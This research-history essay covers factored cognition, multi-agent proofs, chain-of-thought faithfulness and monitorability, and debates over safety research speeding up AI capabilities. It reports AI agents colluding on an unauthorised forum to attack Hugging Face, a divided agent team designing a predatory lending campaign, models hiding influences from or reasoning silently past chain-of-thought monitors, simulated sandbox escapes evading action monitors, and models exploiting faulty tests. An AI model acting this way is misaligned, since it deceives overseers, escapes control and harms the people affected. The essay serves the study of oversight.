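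Anthropic's largest published examples are two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, both from 2026. Dozens of agents wrote the first in 11 days. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project, so Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements still to be proved in one shared structure. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which ones were ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

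The second proof did not use Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a database and file repository. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect instructions, but otherwise let the agents organise themselves.

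According to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead spent its first ten minutes setting up tables for tasks, plans and notes. It then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, they had proved three statements. The lead set aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. Later, helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead. One agent had given the hardest statement, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, less than a 1% chance of being finished. About 750 helpers split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it.

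The whole proof took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second team had a newer model and started from lemmas and milestones.

This is a deeper tree than any that Ought completed with people, but two things made it easier. The agents could read one another's notes, so a helper deep in the tree could find out what its piece was for. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faulty proofs are rejected before they enter the tree, so the $p^n$ problem mostly disappears and mistakes waste time instead of spoiling the result. A badly chosen subtask also does limited harm, because the final proof still has to follow from pieces Lean has accepted. Christiano and Ought were mainly interested in questions for which no such checker exists.

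### Delegation that models learn in training

Programmers wrote the splitting rule for OpenAI's book summaries, and MAKER's steps were fixed before it started. ADaPT and the first Recursive Language Models used prompts to get an existing model to split tasks. A model can also be trained to split them. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 runs in which a much larger model had split up long inputs. Its results on their four tasks improved by a median of 28%. They concentrated on training the top-level model, reasoning that answering a delegated question takes no special skill. A model in Christiano's 2018 experiments had also learned splitting by imitation.

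OpenAI has gone further by sometimes training models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to reach goals together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* draws on interviews with Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI. Brown thought that earlier attempts to make agents work together had guided them too closely. He also said the training was difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

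In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Brown gave most of the credit to the model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10%" to the use of many agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain also came from going from one agent to ten, and teams of 10 or 30 caught up with a team of 100 if they had more time.

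Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much adding agents speeds up work. In a standard economic formula, $N$ workers do $N^\lambda$ times as much work as one in the same time, where $\lambda$ would be 1 if they never got in one another's way. Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of one OpenAI model, about the same as for people. By this formula, 1,000 agents would work between 32 and 126 times as fast as one. Some evidence suggests that teams can also do work that a single agent can't. Researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that a team completed and a single agent never did, however long it had.

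Agents still seem to cooperate best in the way factored cognition prescribes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and answer, but have difficulty when they must deal with one another as equals.

A programmer who writes the splitting rule by hand can know in advance what each call will see. When models choose the split themselves, someone has to check the choice as well as the answers, and reading 2,418 subtasks would be tedious. An agent with a narrow assignment may also not see what the whole task is for. In a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, a bank asked for ways to earn more from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. A team with divided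 roles designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that the team scored 0.8 out of 1 for business results and 0.35 for ethics, compared with 0.1 and 1.0 for the single agent. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, so dividing the work doesn't inevitably cause it.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in.

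## What decomposition research gave to safety

Much of what people know about the Hugging Face attack comes from reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Ought had wanted people to be able to check an AI system's steps, and here they could at least read them afterwards. But reading them helps only if they are faithful, meaning they reflect what determined the model's behaviour.

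Two studies from 2023 gave reasons to doubt that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that demographic details could sway a model's answers without being mentioned in its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and the model often gave the same answer, which suggests that it had not relied on the text. In July 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, all but one of them at Anthropic, tested whether splitting questions up would reduce both problems.

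### Which band formed first

One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in free-form sentences before answering. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it still writes one continuous text, but as a series of subquestions and answers, which state that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004.

Factored decomposition splits the work across several model calls. The first call lists the subquestions, and a separate call answers each one in a new context, without the original question or the other subquestions. The program passes the answers back to the model, which inserts them into any subquestions that depend on them. This repeats until the model signals that it has enough information to answer the original question. A final call then chooses an answer based on the original question and all the subquestions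 with their answers.

If the user adds that Paramore probably came first, the calls that supply the dates don't include this hint, just as the worker adding 5 + 7 didn't see the hint about the apples. But the hint can still affect the wording of a subquestion, and in the final call, which includes the hint, the model may disregard answers that contradict it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected a hint at the final step to do less harm than one that had biased the reasoning itself.

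### Truncating, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's actual reasoning with the reasoning it writes, so the study measured faithfulness indirectly. One test cut off the written reasoning after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first step as after the last, the later steps probably made little difference. Another test had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue from there, to see whether the answer changed.

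The bias tests added a cue to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Either the user suggested a wrong answer, or the correct choice in every worked example was "A". The researchers never saw the model mention these cues in the reasoning they checked, so a fall in accuracy meant that the reasoning had left out something that affected the answer.

They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3:

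| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means the model needed more of its reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
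| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points (probably noise) |

Factored decomposition scored best on every measure of faithfulness but worst on accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, and factored decomposition kept about a third of chain of thought's improvement over that baseline. On elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, slightly below the 88.0% for answering directly. Accuracy suffered partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them without getting an answer.

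The middle column is the most informative for factored cognition. Writing the reasoning as subquestions made the model rely more on that reasoning, but it also made the suggested answer more harmful. Only separate contexts reduced that harm. The protection against hidden influences therefore came from separating the contexts, which least-to-most prompting and most agent frameworks did not do.

These measures have weaknesses. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it later will keep its answer, but this does not show that its reasoning was unfaithful. The study also covers only one model, now very old, and four sets of fairly short questions.

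In another test, users introduced themselves as holding some opinion and then asked a related question. A model that ignored the opinion should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed 4.7% of the time with chain of thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition. This increase probably wasn't a success for isolation, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the subquestions had probably just left out the user's opinion. This omission helps when the prompt contains a misleading hint, but the program cannot distinguish a misleading hint from a relevant fact.

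### What reasoning models mention

The model in that study wrote out its reasoning because a prompt told it to. Later reasoning models learned to do so through reinforcement learning, which seems to have made them more faithful, though not reliably so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it tested only one kind of hint on one benchmark. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?*. How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, according to *Lie to Me*.

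The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, such as arguing for the same answer to two questions that logically need opposite ones. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Many researchers now ask the more practical question of whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect what a system is doing. They call this monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two case studies showing that monitorability and faithfulness do not always occur together. In one, a monitor could tell which answers an authority's hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause.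 In the other, which concerned security vulnerabilities, the internals contained relevant evidence, but the monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

The low figures for hints may therefore understate how useful written reasoning is for oversight. A model can adopt a suggested answer at the last moment without reasoning about it, but planning to break into a server takes more work. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when another condition also shaped the steps leading to it.

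### Why readable reasoning could be a large benefit

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The paper has about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its central argument is that a long enough calculation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, must pass through the text that the model writes. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written tokens.

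On hard tasks, the model has to write down some of its reasoning, and by default people can understand it. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself to another computer unnoticed, probably require written planning. On easier tasks, models often think out loud anyway, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The text can be a useful warning even when it is incomplete.

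OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this with 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run and may be slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

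This has moved from research proposal to practice. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had reported that the company monitored its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

### How quickly it weakened

Korbak and colleagues warned that the benefit of written reasoning could disappear. Further reinforcement learning might make the text drift from readable English. If developers train the reasoning to look acceptable, models might learn to hide things. New designs might also let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

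In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can deliberately hide their reasoning was still reassuring. Researchers told models to follow a restriction while reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when working on a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. An earlier model, told to avoid "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

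Six months later, however, GPT-6 Astra obeyed such instructions far more often. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the rate rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some simulated attacks, Astra succeeded without writing any reasoning.

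Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take about six minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model may now be able to form a plan internally that it once had to write out. Part of the reason may be Astra's recurrent depth, which reuses some layers before each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

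Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in AISI's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The March study found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, so the effect probably depends on how developers use it.

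There are reasons not to write monitoring off. OpenAI says its findings about Astra come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. In AISI's tests, models still had trouble leaving out specified content when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. And watching actions alone has its own problems. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, up from less than 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs.)

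Still, the case for fragility is much stronger than it was in 2025. Competition is also part of it, since a company that avoids designs like Astra's may fall behind. Korbak, Balesni and a third co-author, Jasmine Wang, later worked at OpenAI and pressed for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026. They suspect it was because of this advocacy, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

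### Isolation on current models

If models can leave more out of their written reasoning, factored decomposition becomes more attractive in one respect. The program controls what each call receives, so a hint withheld from a call can't influence its answer, whether or not the model reports its reasoning fully.

This protection is limited, however, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently can also do a lot of unseen reasoning about a single subquestion, and it may guess what the subquestion is for. Someone still has to check the calls that split the question and combine the answers, because the model has the full context in those calls.

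If anyone has repeated the 2023 comparison on a current reasoning model, the result is not widely known. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a fairly similar method. It has a model split a scientific claim into conditions, checks each one against the evidence, and combines the results into a verdict or gives none. Removing the split changed the balance between errors and unanswered questions only moderately. But the paper concerns whether the verdicts are right, which doesn't establish faithfulness, because a system can reach correct verdicts through reasoning it doesn't report. The loss of accuracy from decomposition may well have changed since 2023, as newer models should be better at writing subquestions that stand alone. It is harder to guess whether the gain in faithfulness has survived.

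### Which benefits came from where

The Anthropic study belongs to the factored cognition tradition. It cites Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk, the Primer, *Iterated Decomposition* and the amplification paper. Ethan Perez, who set its direction, had thanked Christiano in 2020 for feedback on his own question-splitting paper. Another co-author, Sam Bowman, was one of the three people Ought had named as interested in factored cognition. There is therefore good evidence that safety research benefited from this tradition through the finding that isolation reduces hidden influences. Perez and Bowman also co-wrote the two 2023 papers that supplied the study's measures of faithfulness, so the same small group did much to show that chains of thought can mislead.

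The larger benefit, monitoring the reasoning of deployed models, came from chain of thought itself. Models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their answers, and monitors would have that text to read even if Ought had never existed. Korbak and colleagues credit the discovery of chain of thought to Reynolds and McDonell, Kojima, and Wei, and cite nothing by Ought or on factored cognition. But some of the people who wanted to use the text for oversight came from that research. Korbak's coauthors include Barnes, Evans, Perez and Shlegeris, who had all worked on amplification, debate or question decomposition.

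Korbak and colleagues' advice on training is also in tension with Ought's. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps of a process directly, whereas Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its steps look may make those steps a less reliable guide to what it is doing. They still think a developer might reasonably supervise the steps if doing so greatly improved the model's alignment and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

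## How much credit or blame the research deserves

How much credit or blame Ought deserves for chain-of-thought prompting depends on its counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its research. If somebody else was about to find the same method, Ought would deserve little of either, even if Google had taken the method straight from Ought. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the dates on which different people found the method give a rough idea.

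### Counting the gap to the next discoverer

Suppose a method becomes public $g$ months before anyone else would have published it, and a share $d$ of the field's progress in those months depends on it. Without the method, the field would be $g \times d$ months behind at the end of that period. From then on it would have the method either way, so the difference stays the same. The discoverer therefore sped up the field by roughly $g \times d$ months.

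$d$ covers only the months of the gap. Few people were using chain of thought in 2021, so $d$ isn't large for that year just because the technique became essential to the reasoning models of 2024. But if each step in a long line of work had to wait for the one before, a month's delay at the start would delay everything after it by a month, and $d$ would be close to 1 for that kind of progress.

The papers on step-by-step reasoning came out close together. Recchia's paper on longhand arithmetic appeared in September 2021, Cobbe's on school maths in October, Nye's on scratchpads at the end of November and Wei's on chain-of-thought prompting at the end of January 2022. Nobody has measured $d$, so the table uses a low guess and a high one:

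| Gap | Length | Speed-up if $d$ is 10% | Speed-up if $d$ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper to the next | About 1.5 months | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | About 5 months | 2 weeks | 2.5 months |
| July 2020 to January 2022 | 18 months | Nearly 2 months | 9 months |

The papers weren't fully independent, since Wei and colleagues built on work by Cobbe and Nye. Using the five-month gap allows for this, because it means assuming that without the earliest paper, the idea would not have appeared until the last one.

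The 18-month gap, which starts with the AI Dungeon players, measures how long the trick took to spread. If everyone had heard of it at once, and half of all progress had depended on it, the field could have gained an estimated nine months. No single player contributed nearly that much, because several people found the trick within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, each only weeks ahead of the next.

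Ought's expected contribution is these figures multiplied by the probability that the discoverer got the idea from safety research. A probability of 5% is probably generous, since no documented link connects Ought to Nye's paper or Wei's. The result is about 18 hours with the five-month gap and the low guess for $d$, and two weeks with the 18-month gap and the high guess.

By contrast, Robertson and EleutherAI probably did get the idea from safety research, but they made almost no difference to the timing. Without them, the players would still have found the trick in July 2020, and the Google papers would most likely have come out when they did.

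### If the models weren't ready

The gap should only start once a method is of some use. If $t_1$ is when somebody first finds it, $t_2$ is when the next person would have, and $t_m$ is when models become good enough to benefit, then

$$g = t_2 - \max(t_1, t_m)$$

or zero if that is negative. Take July 2020 for $t_1$ and January 2022 for $t_2$. If GPT-3 was already good enough, the gap is the full 18 months. If models only became good enough in the middle of 2021, it is about seven. If it took PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, there was no gap at all, and the players' trick was simply early.

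The evidence on $t_m$ is mixed. The original GPT-3 did badly on GSM8K even with a chain of thought, while a later version did much better. But writing out the steps had already helped the original model a lot on EleutherAI's simplest arithmetic problems. So in 2020 the method worked on toy problems, but probably on few tasks with commercial value.

Weak models are only a partial answer, though. A laboratory that knew about the trick in 2020 could have trained a model to use it, as Cobbe and Nye did a year later, without waiting for a model that could use it from a prompt.

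### The argument over the lost months

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, used this history to argue that safety researchers should stop excusing work that makes AI more capable. Conjecture was partly responding to Christiano, who had defended research on training models from human ratings. He thought others would have done such research anyway, and that holding it back would create an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that somebody could later make all at once.

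Conjecture used chain of thought as its example of a delay that helped. Its essay claimed that hardly anyone outside a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about the method for a few years, though the period was actually about 18 months. Once the method was public, laboratories trained models to use it and the models became much more capable. Conjecture argued that the gap between the method's discovery and its spread had "drastically slowed down progress", and that closing an overhang just meant finding capabilities sooner.

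One of the replies in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* is almost certainly Christiano's, since it closely matches what he published under his own name that July. He doubted that AI Dungeon was the source of the idea. In his account, people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, it was the obvious thing to try if you wanted a model to do maths, and it caught on when models became smart enough to use it, around the time of PaLM. He thought the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive, and that any effect must have come from investment growing later than it otherwise would have.

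He also asked what the field had gained from training models on chains of thought, since ChatGPT didn't seem to depend on it. Conjecture answered that several sources had confirmed the AI Dungeon story, that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained ChatGPT, and that PaLM showed the method's value. But PaLM's maths scores came from prompting, so they are poor evidence about training. Conjecture also argued that more impressive models bring in money, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed.

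Conjecture has turned out to be right that the method is important, since models trained to write long chains of thought now lead the field. But what happened after January 2022 supports Christiano's view that the delay made little difference. Chain of thought was widely known from then on. Nye and colleagues had already suggested rewarding models for useful scratchpads, and Zelikman published a way to train on successful chains in 2022, yet OpenAI's o1 didn't appear until September 2024. Because it took more than two and a half years to get from a famous paper to a product, ignorance of the method probably wasn't what held the field back in 2020. The follow-up work could conceivably have had to happen in order, so that an earlier paper would have started it sooner, but it also needed better base models and more computing power, which an earlier paper wouldn't have supplied.

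Christiano added in July that chain of thought had come up inside OpenAI before GPT-3 was trained. This makes the discovery look more inevitable, but Christiano and other safety researchers worked at OpenAI at the time, and he had been writing about decomposition for years, so they may well have been the ones who raised it. That is probably the best remaining case for a hidden influence of safety research on chain of thought, and it rests on one sentence from someone with a stake in the question.

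Conjecture also objected to "someone else would have done it" on the grounds that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher reasons this way. This is a good point, because counting people one at a time can understate their combined effect. If three people each find something in the same week, each has a counterfactual contribution of a few days, but without all three the discovery might have taken years. The remedy is to consider what would have happened without the whole group. If Robertson, EleutherAI, Ought and MIRI were all removed, the AI Dungeon players, Recchia, Nye and Wei would still be there. So removing all the safety researchers would have delayed chain of thought by about as much as removing any one of them, unless the discussions inside OpenAI mattered more than anyone has said.

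### Whether an early push compounds

Conjecture's essay also argues that a small early push has large effects later, because progress compounds. It illustrates this with a graph in which one exponential curve starts slightly above another and reaches a dangerous level of capability much sooner.

A commenter who was apparently Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that compounding makes no difference on an exponential. Suppose capability grows as $C_0 e^{kt}$ and a discovery multiplies it by $1 + \varepsilon$. The field then reaches every later level sooner by

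$$\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}$$

and this doesn't depend on when the discovery happens. All that you have to estimate is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, which is what $g \times d$ tries to do. Shah also pointed out that the "small" push in the graph was worth a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

In reply, Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows at 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the field had $20 billion to begin with, that would have grown to about $124 billion over the same period. The extra money would still be 10% of that, and the field would still be about six months ahead, as at the start.

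Another commenter thought that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential, and it would. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so that $dC/dt = kC^2$, then a 10% jump removes about 9% of the remaining time, which is eleven months if the deadline is ten years off and two months if it is two years off. Growth of this kind could happen once AI does much of the research on AI, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that progress was following such a curve.

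A further comment, which also reads like Christiano's, tried to put a number on the harm that safety research does by accident. It uses three quantities:

- $A$ is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- $B$ is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities by accident, compared with someone who is trying to. The comment guesses 10%.
- $C$ is how bad a month's acceleration of capabilities is, compared with how good a month's acceleration of safety research is. The comment guesses 10.

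The harm is then $A \times B \times C$ of the benefit, or 1% to 10%. Christiano, if it was him, thought the figure was nearer 1%, because chips, money and product experience also drive progress. He acknowledged that other safety researchers often put $B$ around 1, and around 10 for good alignment work. If $B$ is 10, the harm equals the benefit even with the lowest value of $A$. The dispute is therefore mostly about $B$, and for Ought the evidence favours a low value. Ought spent years on a method similar to those that later made models more capable, but hardly any of its work can be traced into those later methods.

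### Christiano's case for better agents

In July 2023 Christiano argued that speeding up the development of language-model agents was roughly neutral for safety, and might be good. He wrote this because the evaluation team he had helped start at ARC had to decide how much to publish about the agents it was building, and publishing was easier to justify if better agents weren't harmful.

Part of Christiano's case came directly from factored cognition. In an agent made of model calls, each part does a task that a person can understand, and the parts are joined by messages that a person can read. An agent like AutoGPT takes steps that people would rate highly given the goal, and nobody has to give it a numerical target that it might learn to cheat. Better agents would also let people reach any given level of capability with smaller models. Christiano thought this would make deception less likely,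 because he associated deception with large models trained end to end, as one piece, on the final result.

The rest of the case was about overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models, and Christiano worried that agents might be getting only millions. If so, a later rush of money would produce a sudden jump. Work done now would use up the easy improvements in advance. He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. If a share $c$ of each lost day comes back, and a later day is worth $v$ times as much for safety as a day now, the trade breaks even when

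$$c \times v = 1$$

With $c$ at 0.5, later days must be worth twice as much as earlier ones for the trade to be worthwhile. With $c$ at 0.9, they must be worth only 11% more, and with $c$ at 0 the trade is never worthwhile. Christiano thought later days were worth about twice as much or more, because researchers would have real dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying attention. He called his view ambivalent and tentative, and he strongly discouraged people from treating it as a reason to work on agents, since companies would do that work anyway.

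The weak point is $c$, which is a guess that the evidence offered at the time didn't support very well. In the February discussion, someone from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, described preliminary data in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. If that holds for AI, the lost day is not recovered later.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted that publishing information about capabilities was probably good but rejected the argument about agents. He said Christiano was describing one particular way of building them. In his view, AutoGPT didn't really work, and he knew of no reasonable task on which splitting work among separate model calls did better than a well-written prompt. When someone suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, he agreed it was a good example. He expected developers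 to get agents by training models end to end, with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. He thought such agents would be hard to inspect and that this was among the worst ways for AI to develop.

Christiano replied that models were improving by copying the steps people take when they think, and that he expected this to continue. He revised his post to make clear that he was defending better scaffolds and not end-to-end training. Between them, the two made several predictions definite enough to check:

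| Prediction in 2023 | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage of reasoning in steps and using tools over answering directly will keep growing | Christiano | Right |
| End-to-end training will make only a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Models trained end to end will still reason in steps that look human | Christiano | Right through 2025, less clearly so since |
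| A 50% chance that hiding context from subtasks will help about as much as chain of thought | Christiano | True for some tasks, such as very long inputs |
| Agents could become as useful as people before they seriously cheat on their objectives | Christiano, as a possibility | Wrong |
| Developers will turn to reinforcement learning in complicated environments | Habryka | Right |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful as reasoning moves inside the model | Habryka | Mixed, but more plausible since September 2026 |

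Habryka was right about the question that mattered most to the argument, since the field did take up end-to-end training. Reinforcement learning for agents has become a research field, and OpenAI trains some models together with other agents and tools. But Christiano was less wrong about this than he looks in the table. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning seem to come from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, and the gains for an answer of any fixed length are smaller.

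Habryka's prediction about faithfulness is harder to judge. The first reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, which counted against it. A later commenter called it largely falsified, arguing that transformers couldn't reliably combine even two facts without writing anything down. AISI's maths tests have since shown how much GPT-6 Astra can work out without writing. The commenter had made an exception for new model designs, and Astra's recurrent depth may be one, but this silent reasoning is the outcome Habryka was worried about.

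The failed prediction about cheating also matters. By 2025 models were already exploiting faulty tests, well before agents were as useful as people at most jobs. Christiano's safety argument assumed that nobody would reward agents for measurable results, but companies do because it works. His argument may still be correct for the agents he described, though people mostly build other kinds.

### Beliefs and plans in a text file

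The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a stronger version of the case in a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They argued that the rise of language agents should lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe from loss of control over AI by about a factor of ten.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had split such a catastrophe into steps. Assuming someone builds AI with general abilities like a person's, he put a probability of 0.4 on AI that doesn't seek power being much harder to build than AI that does. If so, he put 0.65 on some systems meeting situations that make them seek power, then 0.4 on this going far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and 0.95 on that being a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents reduced both 0.4s very substantially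 and the 0.65 moderately. As an illustration, replacing the first three numbers with 0.15, 0.5 and 0.13 would give about 0.9%.

Their model of an agent was a resident of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a file of memories in plain English. A language model rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, began one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking for votes, and you can read why in his file.

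Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three known problems. First, people often reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment, an AI that had to collect apples and avoid monsters kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent with its goals written down can treat shields as only a means of staying safe. Third, neural networks are hard to interpret, but a language agent keeps its beliefs and plans in a file that is easy to read.

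However, the language model reading the file is itself a neural network, and nothing guarantees that it will act for the reasons in the file. The studies in which hints changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning are evidence that this can fail. Writing down the goals also doesn't protect against a bad reward if the developer then trains the whole agent on its results. One commenter on Christiano's argument said competition would lead to such training, because once an agent is good enough to earn money, companies will train it further and may destroy the readability that made it safe. Another noted that if one model proposes actions and another scores them, the proposing model can learn to fool the scoring model, even in a system made entirely of language models.

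Splitting up work can also remove a safeguard. A team of agents with divided roles designed the predatory loan campaign that a single agent had refused to. So a factor of ten looks much too large for the agents of 2026. The argument does give a reason to prefer Smallville's design to an equally capable model that plans silently, but developers rarely have that choice.

### Ancestors added afterwards

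Some of the credit that factored cognition gets comes from later accounts of the history. In his July 2023 argument, Christiano pointed to two of his own earlier posts. The 2015 post described something close to today's language-model agents, and the 2016 post described models solving harder problems through chains of thought and decomposition, then training on the results. He admitted he was mostly "feeling proud of my picture holding up well". The posts are good evidence that he had the idea early, but they don't show that anyone at Google read them.

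Other apparent links come from how work was classified. Habryka used AutoGPT as his example of true factored cognition, although no documented link connects its developer to Ought. Ought's Primer has a chapter on chain of thought, which makes the method look like a branch of factored cognition, but the Primer came out eight months after Wei's paper. LangChain's glossary includes the Primer, which can mislead readers in the same way.

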